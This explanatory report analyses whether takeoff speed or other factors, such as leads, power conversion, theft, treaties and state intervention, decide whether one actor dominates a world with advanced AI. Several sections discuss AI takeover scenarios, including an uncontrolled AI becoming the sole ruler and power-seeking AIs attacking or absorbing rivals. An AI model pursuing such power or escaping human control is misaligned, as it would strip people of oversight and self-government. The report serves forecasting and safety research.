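# Whether takeoff speed or other factors mainly determine AI unipolarity

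## What AI unipolarity means and what could bring it about

AI unipolarity is a possible result of advanced artificial intelligence in which one actor can decide the world's course and no rival can stop it. Multipolarity is the opposite result, in which several actors keep enough power to check one another. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the subject for two decades, and governments have since taken it up too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as one sign of a widespread American belief that the United States and China are already racing.

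Many forecasts start with how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to ability far beyond any human's. If this takes days, the first project to start will probably finish before any other begins. If it takes years, several projects can go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever get far ahead. The blogger pimpale reasons this way in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* and concludes that a single winner is less likely when progress is slow. Others doubt that speed matters that much. They point out that governments can seize companies, rivals can steal from the leader or sabotage it, and the leader may choose to hold back.

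### The terms

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how short that period is in calendar time. If a company's system matches skilled professionals at nearly every kind of work in January 2030 and outclasses every human at all of it by January 2032, the takeoff lasts two years. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

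Writers use "fast" and "slow" takeoff to mean different durations. For pimpale, a fast takeoff lasts hours to weeks and a slow one lasts months to years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, uses "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Two forecasters who both expect a takeoff of eighteen months can therefore sound as if they disagree, so it is safer to state the expected duration.

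A lead is how far the first actor is ahead of the second, also measured in calendar time. If the runner-up reaches in September what the leader could do in March, the lead is six months. The leader must still turn its better AI into economic, military or political strength that rivals cannot match, a step called power conversion. For example, an AI might design a missile defence in an afternoon, but its owner might still need three years to build the interceptors.

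A world is unipolar if one government could disarm all the others whenever it chose while losing little itself, even if it rules mildly. If the United States and China can each refuse the other's demands and survive the consequences, the world is multipolar, however unequal they are.

The last term is decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom uses for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. A state that could destroy every rival's nuclear weapons before any of them could launch would probably have one, even if it never used that ability. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also cautions that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant actor may also have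 to be safe from every present and future attack.

Other writers define a decisive advantage slightly differently. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe it as overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. The most important difference here is that pimpale's definition includes the political will to use the advantage. A weapon that killed 99% of humanity might serve a terrorist group, but no democracy would use it, so on this definition it is a decisive advantage for the terrorists but not for the democracy. A leader who would never act therefore has no advantage at all, and restraint can't be treated as a separate influence on the result. Bostrom's definition separates ability from will, which is necessary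 for analysing what brings unipolarity about. It also allows for an actor that holds a decisive advantage but leaves it unused and lets its rivals catch up, which makes the outcome multipolar.

### Who the single pole could be

In most policy writing on AI unipolarity, the dominant actor is a state. In international relations terms, the world today is an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive advantage could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy.

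A company would find it harder than a state to become a pole. pimpale separates capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while they stay secret, such as a drone swarm that an AI laboratory hides from the state. A state can threaten openly, but a company that did so would invite its own government to step in. A corporate pole therefore seems to need either secrecy or a government that is unable or unwilling to act.

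An alliance could also be the pole if its members act together. Amadori and colleagues describe writers who hope that a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States will stay ahead and then press everyone else into a non-proliferation regime. An international body could be the pole too, such as an agency set up by the major powers with the sole right to build the most capable systems. Finally, Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI outside human control might become the "hierarch".

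Whether to count that last case as unipolar makes a large difference to a forecast. One author on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, gives about 17% to a unipolar outcome, 25% to a multipolar one and 58% to existential catastrophe, by which the author means that humanity is destroyed or disempowered. The author puts every AI takeover in the third category. If a takeover by a single AI counted as unipolar instead, the author's probability of unipolarity could be anything from 17% to 75% without any change in the author's beliefs, depending on how likely a catastrophe is to leave one AI in charge. From here on, this report counts an AI system that answers to nobody as a pole like any other.

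### Joint projects

The same difficulty arises when the leading powers build advanced AI together. The LessWrong author imagines the nuclear-armed states moving all work on the most capable systems into one complex of data centres. They inspect one another for secret projects and eventually build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. The author classifies this as multipolar because no single nation has a decisive advantage over the others.

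pimpale classifies a similar arrangement the other way. An enforceable treaty creating a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European states run jointly, would in pimpale's view give a decisive strategic advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge.

An older concept of Bostrom's supports pimpale. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Nor does a singleton have to be monolithic: it can contain any number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy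 does. A single world authority over AI would be a singleton if it had these powers, no matter how many countries shared in running it. (Bostrom casts the net wider still and admits a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same values. That is too wide for a forecast about who ends up on top, since there would be nobody to name.)

The choice of definition can reverse the apparent effect of takeoff speed. A slow takeoff gives states more time to negotiate a joint project. That extra time favours multipolarity, as is usually argued, if joint projects count as multipolar, but it favours unipolarity if they count as unipolar. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore report opposite effects.

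From here on, a joint project counts as unipolar if its members act through one body and no member could stop it or build a rival with what it holds on its own. If the members keep their own advanced chips and copies of the AI, or forces able to destroy the shared data centres, they can still check one another and the outcome is multipolar. Votes inside the project do not change this, just as elections inside a country do not make it several countries. A veto written into the charter counts as a check only if the member casting it could enforce it. Real designs differ on these points. It also helps to specify who holds the power in any unipolar forecast, since someone who dreads rule by one nation may be content with rule by a body in which all nations have a share.

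### What else could decide the outcome

Six other factors compete with takeoff speed.

- Government intervention: a state can seize, restrict or shut down the leading developer, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, thought it likelier that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with stealing the world's.
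- International agreement: states can jointly halt or limit development, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a mutual halt can be in each state's own interest when the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected gain from supremacy.
- Mergers and alliances: companies can combine and states can pool their efforts, which may turn several contenders into one or help those behind to catch up.
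- Security against theft: a leader can lose its lead overnight if someone copies its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever has them has the model.
- Sabotage and counterbalancing: rivals who are falling behind can band together or attack the leader's project, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that they might go as far as targeted missile strikes.
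- Restraint and alignment cost: a leader can decline to use its advantage, or can use up its lead on alignment cost, meaning the time, computing power and forgone capability that it spends to make its AI do what it intends.

Most of these factors can either prevent unipolarity or help bring it about. A government that takes over a company removes a private pole and may create a national one. A treaty can keep several powers level or put one agency in control. The factors also affect one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes foreign governments' fear of "trampling", in which the United States would use an AI advantage to threaten their countries' survival. If a leader intends to hold back but cannot convince its rivals, they have much the same reason to sabotage it as if it intended conquest.

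### What "mainly determines" could mean

The claim that takeoff speed mainly determines polarity could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Takeoff speed is a cause of unipolarity if shortening the takeoff from ten years to ten days would make a single pole more likely, with everything else held fixed, including the lead and the behaviour of governments and thieves. The obvious mechanism is that a six-month lead is a much bigger gap in ability when AI is improving quickly. Amadori and colleagues report a stronger version of this argument among people who expect one actor to dominate, which is that once AI does most of the work of AI research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are doubtful. They argue that very advanced AI might well defeat an opponent equipped with today's systems and still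 fail to defeat one whose systems are only slightly behind. This dispute is partly about how fast the gap grows, which concerns speed, and partly about how much advantage a given gap provides in a conflict, which is a matter of power conversion.

A different claim is that speed matters only because it leaves the other factors less time. Legislatures, negotiators and spies all need months or years to act, so a ten-day takeoff would produce one winner mainly because nobody managed to intervene. On this view, speed would lose most of its importance if governments had prepared in advance and could shut down a data centre within an hour. Christiano's 2014 comments partly support it. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, "especially if it came as a surprise to most of the world". A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might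 end up with 90% after a sudden change in which resources matter; if the change were slow, it "wouldn't much matter". Christiano also thought that clearer communication and decision-making could make such a shock much less likely. Early preparation can replace slowing down if speed matters only because it limits the time to respond, but it is at best a partial substitute if speed also widens the gap in ability between developers.

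Neither claim establishes whether takeoff speed accounts for most of the disagreement among forecasters. That depends on its share of variance, which is how much of the spread in forecasts would disappear if takeoff speed were known. A factor can strongly affect the outcome and still account for none of the disagreement. For example, if ten forecasters all expect a two-year takeoff but are split on whether Washington would nationalise the leading company, speed doesn't explain why they disagree, even though it might matter enormously to what happens.

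Research on actual disagreement mostly covers subjects related to unipolarity, not unipolarity itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examine forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but not how many poles there will be. They find that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They identify takeoff speed as one of three main points of dispute, along with the limits of current methods and how quickly AI spreads through society.

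Amadori and colleagues address polarity more directly. They sort experts' public statements into three doctrines, while granting that many experts hedge between them. Adherents of the "replacement" doctrine generally expect slower progress and no technology that would let one actor prevail over all others. Adherents of the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. A forecaster's view of speed may therefore help predict whether they expect a single pole, but it helps little in predicting whether they expect that pole to be a government or an AI.

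## How to divide a forecast among lead, takeoff length and power conversion

Most arguments that tie unipolarity to takeoff speed go back to chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which compares the gap between competing projects with the length of the takeoff. Bostrom argues that a takeoff of days favours a single winner, one of many years doesn't, and one of intermediate length could go either way.

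The comparison requires a rough estimate of the gap, and Bostrom looked for one in the Cold War. In six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important, the second country trailed the first by about 49 months (fission bomb), 36 (fusion bomb), 4 (satellite launch), 1 (human spaceflight), 4 (intercontinental missiles) and 60 (missiles with several independently targeted warheads). All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But the sample is small, and all six technologies needed factories and test sites. Software lags may be different, and Bostrom admits that clear examples of typical ones are hard to find.

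### Why a short lead can be enough

A lead can be shorter than the takeoff and still be decisive. In an example of Bostrom's, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader enters it six months before its rival, so their takeoffs overlap for six months. Each project's AI needs nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

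A toy model in the same book shows how steep the last stretch could be. Capacity doubles every 18 months while people do all the work. Once the AI reaches the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. A rival one month behind is about 7% weaker when the leader reaches the crossover. When the leader has grown a thousandfold from there, the rival is at only about 25 times the crossover level. The exact figures mean little, because the curve goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover, which no real system could do.

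More recent work also assumes that much of the progress comes late in the takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the AI is only halfway there after about 15. A rival three months behind would therefore be about halfway when the leader finished.

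### A condition for dominance

These comparisons stop at the end of the takeoff, when the leader has far better AI but not necessarily any more power. Call the leader's lead L, the length of the takeoff T, and the time that power conversion takes C. As a first approximation, a leader becomes dominant by racing only if

L > T + C,

nobody blocks it, and it chooses to press on. After T + C months the leader has finished its takeoff and turned the result into power. After L months its rival enters the takeoff. With a lead of eight months, a takeoff of three and a conversion time of four, the leader gets there a month before the rival has even started.

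A fast takeoff can't produce unipolarity if the leader needs longer than its lead to convert AI capability into power. If the necessary weapons take three years to build, a leader with an eight-month lead will fail to become dominant whether its takeoff lasts a year or a weekend. If conversion takes only a week, the length of the takeoff can determine whether the leader succeeds.

The inequality is also too strict. It rules out success for Bostrom's leader, which has a six-month lead in a twelve-month takeoff, because it assumes that a rival can resist from the day its own takeoff begins. If the rival can resist only when it is R months into its takeoff, the leader needs L + R > T + C. If the rival in Bostrom's example can't resist before the crossover, R is nine months, and the leader succeeds if conversion takes less than three months.

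### How long power conversion takes

Wu (2022) notes in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that nearly seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic explosion in July 1945. Wu argues that rivals can make good use of such an interval because they only need a way to stop the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the means to dominate. *Against racing to AGI* describes a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. If that is right, even much better AI would turn into power slowly.

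Others expect an AI lead to turn into power quickly. Amadori and colleagues quote the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. His view requires the conversion to take only months too.

How easily an AI lead converts into power probably depends on the weapon. As pimpale notes, nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and bioweapons require a laboratory, while cyberweapons require only a computer. It also depends on the size of the actor. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano added that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. Another commenter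 thought this requirement was too strong, because controlling a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A state that already has an army starts much closer to that kind of control than a company does.

Some models make power conversion hard to isolate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines the speed of military conversion, hostility and spillovers into a single "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1, so a change in that number could reflect any of them. RAND, by contrast, models technology, deployment, and hardware and capital as separate gaps between competing blocs.

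### A model in which takeoff time cancels out

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Bostrom's: "takeoff time is not causally relevant to polarity." Their subject is a contest between autonomous, power-seeking AIs, and their simplest model has only two of them. For each, the takeoff ends when the AI is acting on its own and has become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The first AI can strike once it has gone through its takeoff and then spent the attack time, A. The second is safe once it has waited out the lag, gone through its own takeoff and then spent the defence time, D. The outcome is unipolar if

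T + A < L + T + D.

T appears on both sides, so it drops out and leaves A < L + D.

This is the earlier condition with attack time as the conversion time and R equal to T + D. The rival can do nothing until its takeoff ends, so a longer takeoff delays both sides equally. If the rival could resist from the first day of its takeoff, T would count in full. Whether takeoff length matters therefore depends heavily on how early in its takeoff the rival can defend itself.

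Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn the inequality into a forecast. Someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack, might put the chance of unipolarity at 92% or more. If the lag averages 15, attack 30 and defence 3, all in the same unit and with modest uncertainty, the chance is about 0.3%. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on them.

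Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity as a guide to the relation between A and D. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's system, the defence works only if both happen to find the same one. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix most flaws, and defence may then have the advantage. They lean towards thinking that attack is quicker than defence, the opposite of Wu's view. Wu's view seems stronger if domination requires armies and factories, and theirs if one AI can disable another over a network.

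The cancellation also depends on both takeoffs lasting equally long. If the leader spends three extra months making its AI safe and the follower doesn't, the lead shrinks by three months. The lead may also depend on takeoff speed. The draft suggests that if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, a long time could pass between the first AI to make the jump and the second.

The model is also all-or-nothing, since a completed defence works however much stronger the attacker is. In reply to Bostrom's point about acceleration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the shape of the takeoff doesn't matter because it changes neither the lag nor the attack and defence times. They concede that it could matter if the chance of winning depended on relative capability. Making the outcome probabilistic isn't enough by itself to make the shape matter. In Gan's model of commercial competition, a lab one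 year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, against one third if all three are level, but the odds depend only on the differences between arrival dates, so they wouldn't change if every lab arrived a month sooner.

### Blocking, pressing on, and routes without a race

A leader with a long enough lead can still fail because its government shuts it down or a rival sabotages its data centres. Theft instead shortens L, perhaps to almost nothing. Leaders may also choose to stop. Bostrom observes that if sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power, they must worry that thirty-five of them will later do the same to the other twenty-five, which gives everyone a reason to respect the existing rules. A single AI wouldn't have this problem, but it might still hesitate if it didn't know whether it was first. In the later versions of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model,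 such uncertainty makes defence more attractive than attack. Additional rivals have the same effect, because the attacker has to beat all of them.

A single pole can also arise without anyone winning a race. The leading developers can merge, or states can sign a treaty that gives one body sole control, and in both cases L may be zero. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent might come to control everything, describes a merger in which an AI with 30% of two rivals' combined resources surrenders to the stronger AI. In return, the stronger AI changes its own goals so that up to 30% of those resources serve the weaker one's aims. Bostrom thinks a treaty could have the same effect even after a takeoff that leaves several powers in place, if those powers create an enforcement agency strong enough to overrule any of them.

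The chance of a unipolar outcome is therefore the sum of two terms. The first is the chance that the lead is long enough, times the chance that nobody blocks the leader if it is, times the chance that the leader presses on if both conditions hold. The second is the chance that this does not happen but a merger or treaty creates a single pole anyway. Takeoff speed can affect any of these chances.

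*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, on LessWrong, estimates the chance of unipolarity at about 17% without dividing the problem this way or conditioning on takeoff speed. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project aims for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that the project aims for a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one quarter for an attempt at unipolarity and three quarters for an attempt at multipolarity. Multiplying gives about 17% for unipolarity and 25% for multipolarity, which leaves 58% for catastrophe.

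The leader's choice therefore affects the estimate a lot. If the chance that it aims for unipolarity were one third, the estimate would change to about 8% unipolar, 50% multipolar and 42% catastrophe. The calculation leaves out the chance that an attempt is blocked, because it assumes every attempt that avoids catastrophe gets the outcome it aimed for. This is odd, since in one of the author's own scenarios rival states catch a secret project and force it to share. Takeoff speed may well have influenced the author's inputs, but these figures don't show how much of the forecast depends on it.

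### A worked example of share of variance

To measure how much of the forecast depends on takeoff speed, a forecaster has to estimate how likely unipolarity is at each speed. The probabilities below are invented, and "open" means that nobody blocks the leader.

| Chance of unipolarity | Path open | Path blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose that fast and slow are equally likely, open and blocked are equally likely, and the two factors are independent. The average chance of unipolarity is then 0.35. The four cases differ from it by 0.45, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.25, so the variance, which is the average of the squares of these differences, is 0.0725.

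The chance of unipolarity averages 0.55 for a fast takeoff and 0.15 for a slow one. Each is 0.20 from the overall average of 0.35, so speed accounts for 0.20², or 0.04, which is about 55% of the variance. The chance averages 0.50 when the path is open and 0.20 when it is blocked. Each is 0.15 from the overall average, so blocking accounts for 0.0225, or 31%. The remaining 0.01, about 14%, comes from an interaction, because a fast takeoff adds 0.6 to the chance of unipolarity when the path is open but only 0.2 when it is blocked.

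Now suppose everyone is 90% sure of a fast takeoff and nothing else changes. The variance a two-valued factor accounts for is the product of the two values' probabilities, times the squared difference between the averages under each value. For speed this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.0144. An open path now averages 0.74 and a blocked one 0.28, so blocking accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.46² = 0.0529. The total variance is 0.0709, so speed's share drops to about 20% and blocking's rises to about 75%, with 5% left for the interaction.

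The causal effects are the same. With an open path, a fast takeoff still raises the chance of unipolarity from 0.2 to 0.8. Speed explains less of the variance only because forecasters are more certain about it. A factor's share of variance therefore depends on what forecasters are uncertain about as well as on the factor's effect.

The percentages also divide only the part of the uncertainty that the two factors can resolve. In the original example, a forecaster who knew both the speed and whether the path was open would still give unipolarity a probability such as 0.8 or 0.3. Together, the two factors account for only about a third of the total uncertainty about whether unipolarity happens.

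### When speed changes the odds of blocking

The example assumes that blocking is just as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, which is hard to believe when governments need months to act. Suppose instead that somebody blocks the leader in 20% of fast takeoffs and 80% of slow ones, and the table stays the same. Speed's share of the variance then depends on what the forecaster learns first. Learning the speed first removes about 80% of the variance and leaves 20% for blocking, while learning first whether the leader is blocked removes about 70% and leaves 30% for speed.

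The two answers differ because a fast takeoff also means the path is probably open, and the overlap between the two factors is attributed to whichever is counted first. Counting speed first makes sense if the question is whether a slower takeoff would prevent unipolarity, since a slower takeoff would also give governments more time to step in. If the question is instead how much difference speed makes once the government's response is known, it makes sense to count speed last.

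Takeoff speed can determine whether there is time for an agreement, but an agreement can also determine the speed. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months if three labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power they may devote to research. Expectations about speed can also change the outcome. *Paths to singleton* compares the problem to predicting what will happen to a burning building, which depends on what the firefighters do, while their actions depend on how the fire would spread without them. Governments that expect a fast takeoff may prepare to block it, and then fast takeoffs would no longer be the ones that escape intervention.

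Gan shows how much the order can matter, though in a calculation about catastrophe rather than polarity. Racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe and labs under the common rule about 6%. The risks differ because racing labs compete for a commercial prize and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the competition first lowers the risk to 12%, so competition appears to explain 91% of the gap. If each lab first counts all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and competition explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65%. The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to anything it gains from speed.

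## The argument that a lead survives a gradual takeoff, and its author's retraction

Bostrom doubted that a takeoff lasting many years would produce a single winner. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it could. He started from Christiano's forecast that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Even in that future, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He withdrew the argument in January 2021.

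### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo begins by claiming that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He estimates that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined. He adds that the best fleets of 1850 were so obsolete by 1860 that one ship of the new type could defeat an entire old fleet.

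No country ever got 30 years ahead of the other great powers. But if progress runs ten times faster, three years bring as much change as thirty once did, and if it runs a hundred times faster, about four months do. A lead of that length should then be enough for dominance. Kokotajlo thought such leads were fairly normal for technology projects. The Soviet Union, for example, got the fission bomb four years after the United States, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project.

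The leader must also keep its lead while everyone else speeds up. In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project makes discoveries, chooses whether to publish or hoard them, and can use its own secrets plus everything public. Since every project has the same public ideas, the one with the most secrets has the most ideas overall, so the leader can stay ahead without out-researching the rest of the world.

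Kokotajlo gave two reasons why a company could hoard for long enough. First, people would leak and spy only slightly more than they do now, however fast the research went. Second, investors, a parent company or a government could support the project for about five years without asking for a profit, as Google's parent company was then doing with the AI laboratory DeepMind. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial inventions secret by law, but it was guarding an entire economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard only itself for a few years.

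In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut that lead to six months midway through the takeoff. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. This seems too generous, because six months at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace bring 5 to 50 years of progress. The leader therefore reaches the 30-year mark only if the speed-up is at least sixtyfold.

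Commenters also questioned the history. One thought that the transplanted Germany would have run out of fuel and steel, since the economy of 1910 couldn't supply a 1939 army. Kokotajlo first replied that it would have conquered western Europe first, then acknowledged that the commenter might be right. The same commenter noted that the United States invaded Afghanistan with close to a 30-year advantage in weapons and still suffered a political defeat.

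Another difficulty with the comparison is that shrinking thirty years to three assumes that turning research into power speeds up as much as research does. The Germany of 1939 would arrive in 1910 with its tanks built and its crews trained, while an AI company with a hoard of secrets mostly has designs. If research runs ten times faster and factories run at their old pace, a three-year lead provides thirty years' worth of designs but three years' worth of production.

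### The mistake

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), stood by the history and by the claim that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He retracted the claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years of takeoff. He had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead measured in calendar time.

Suppose the world publishes 10 new ideas a year and the leader also has 30 secret ones. The runner-up needs three years to gain 30 ideas, so the leader is three years ahead. Suppose also that dominance requires a thirty-year lead, which at this pace means 300 ideas, and that everyone then speeds up tenfold.

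| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas per year | 10 | 100 |
| Leader's secret ideas | 30 | 30 |
| Lead in time | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Ideas needed for dominance | 300 | 300 |
| Lead in time needed for dominance | 30 years | 3 years |

The 2019 argument mistakenly leaves the leader's lead at three years when it reduces the required lead from thirty years to three, so the lead appears exactly sufficient. The runner-up can now gain 30 ideas in 0.3 years, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. To stay three years ahead, it would have to build up 300 secret ideas, which Kokotajlo considers almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

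Acceleration that everyone shares is therefore neutral. It shortens the lead and the requirement by the same factor.

A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate doesn't depend on the lead in ideas in the first place. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". He suggested testing whether the number of years' lead needed for dominance has fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year. The answer matters because if dominance took a fixed amount of calendar time, for instance because missile factories take years to build however fast research goes, a shared speed-up would hurt the leader. Its lead would shrink from three years to 0.3, while it would still need thirty.

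### When acceleration helps the leader

The original conclusion holds if nobody shares anything. Each project's pace then depends only on its own discoveries, and the runner-up reaches every stage three years after the leader. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the example, once both projects are producing 100 ideas a year, a three-year gap amounts to 300 ideas, which gives the leader the lead it needs.

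Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that most of the leader's new ideas would come from outside. If the leader discovers 10% of them in-house and takes 90% from public sources, those sources are like a strong wind that pushes both cars and supplies 90% of the lead car's acceleration. After a year at the faster pace, the leader has gained 100 ideas and the runner-up 90, so the lead has grown from 30 ideas to 40. But the runner-up can now gain 40 ideas in a little over five months, whereas it needed three years to gain 30 before the speed-up.

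The outcome depends on the share of the world's progress that the leader makes and keeps to itself. A leader that starts with 30 secret ideas needs 270 more. It gets them after the takeoff produces 2,700 ideas if it keeps 10% of all new ideas in-house, or after 900 if it keeps 30%. The result is the same whether the 900 ideas arrive over nine years, at ten times the old pace, or over eleven months, at a hundred times.

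Kokotajlo suggested in the review that it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example, this is right only if the takeoff brings as much progress as ninety years at the old pace and the runner-up has no secrets of its own. If the leader keeps 30% of new ideas secret and the runner-up keeps 20%, the gap grows by only 10% of the total, and the leader is back to needing 2,700.

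One commenter defended the essay, arguing that its central claim still held, since a gradual takeoff *can* lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed with the claim but thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to get far enough ahead.

He was also puzzled because the model seemed to conflict with history, in which sudden upsets are frequent and power has become more concentrated over time. Another commenter mentioned the European empires, which used better technology to overrun much of the world. The model is consistent with these empires if ideas spread faster within Europe than beyond it. Europe would then get far ahead of other continents, while no European country got far ahead of its neighbours.

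### Leaks that don't speed up

In practice secrets get out, though the example has so far treated them as permanent. Takeoff speed may greatly affect how many secrets the leader can hold at once.

A commenter on the *Review* argued that leaks and spying depend largely on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as AI research does. A leader could then accumulate far more ideas before its rivals learned of them. Kokotajlo said he had had something like this in mind in 2019. He was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads, but he thought it probably made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change. In a 2025 comment on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he still maintained that technology diffuses at an ordinary human pace even when research runs a hundred times faster.

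Suppose the leader produces 30% of all new ideas and every secret reaches its rivals after two years. The leader's hoard of secret ideas then levels off at two years of its own output. If the world produces 10 ideas a year, the hoard is 6 ideas. At ten times that pace it is 60, and at a hundred times it is 600, twice what dominance requires. But if leaks speed up by the same factor as research, the hoard stays at 6 however fast the takeoff is.

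Takeoff speed therefore matters here because spies and defectors don't leak secrets faster to match it. A leader in a hundredfold speed-up could lose this benefit if its rivals used AI to steal secrets much faster. A leader in a tenfold speed-up could gain some of it through better security. If that security lengthened the delay from two years to ten, the leader would hold 300 ideas.

Stealing an idea may also be quicker than learning to use it. One commenter doubted that a slower team that got the leader's source code could become as skilled with it as the leader within three years, let alone 0.3 years. Another expected AI to speed up the learning too, since much of the testing and adjustment could run automatically. A third said that a better battleship design gave little lasting advantage in the battleship era, because every country with suitable shipyards soon switched to it. On that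 view, a leader's advantage would last longer if it came from infrastructure that rivals lacked.

### Whether a company can afford to hoard

Christiano's objection, in the comments on the 2019 essay, is mainly about money. An AI project needs chips, energy, data and other people's software, and it pays for them by selling its own technology. A project that keeps all its technology to itself earns less than its competitors, buys less computing power and falls behind. If its secrets made it vastly more productive than everyone else, it wouldn't need to hoard them, because it could take over the world by selling products.

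Kokotajlo doubted that last point, because a company growing that fast would attract attention and then "get nationalized or taxed or copied". He and Christiano also disagreed about where AI progress comes from. Kokotajlo attributed much of it to a few exceptional people who talk to one another and can keep secrets. Christiano thought that computing power, energy, data and other software mattered more, and increasingly so as AI became a larger part of the economy.

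Another commenter supported Christiano with a rough estimate. If AI were making the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, at least a tenth of world output would probably be going into AI research, and not even Google could spend on that scale for long without revenue. But the same commenter suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo welcomed the suggestion, which weakens the case that a company must choose between income and secrecy. The runner-up can do the same, though, so this doesn't favour the leader in particular.

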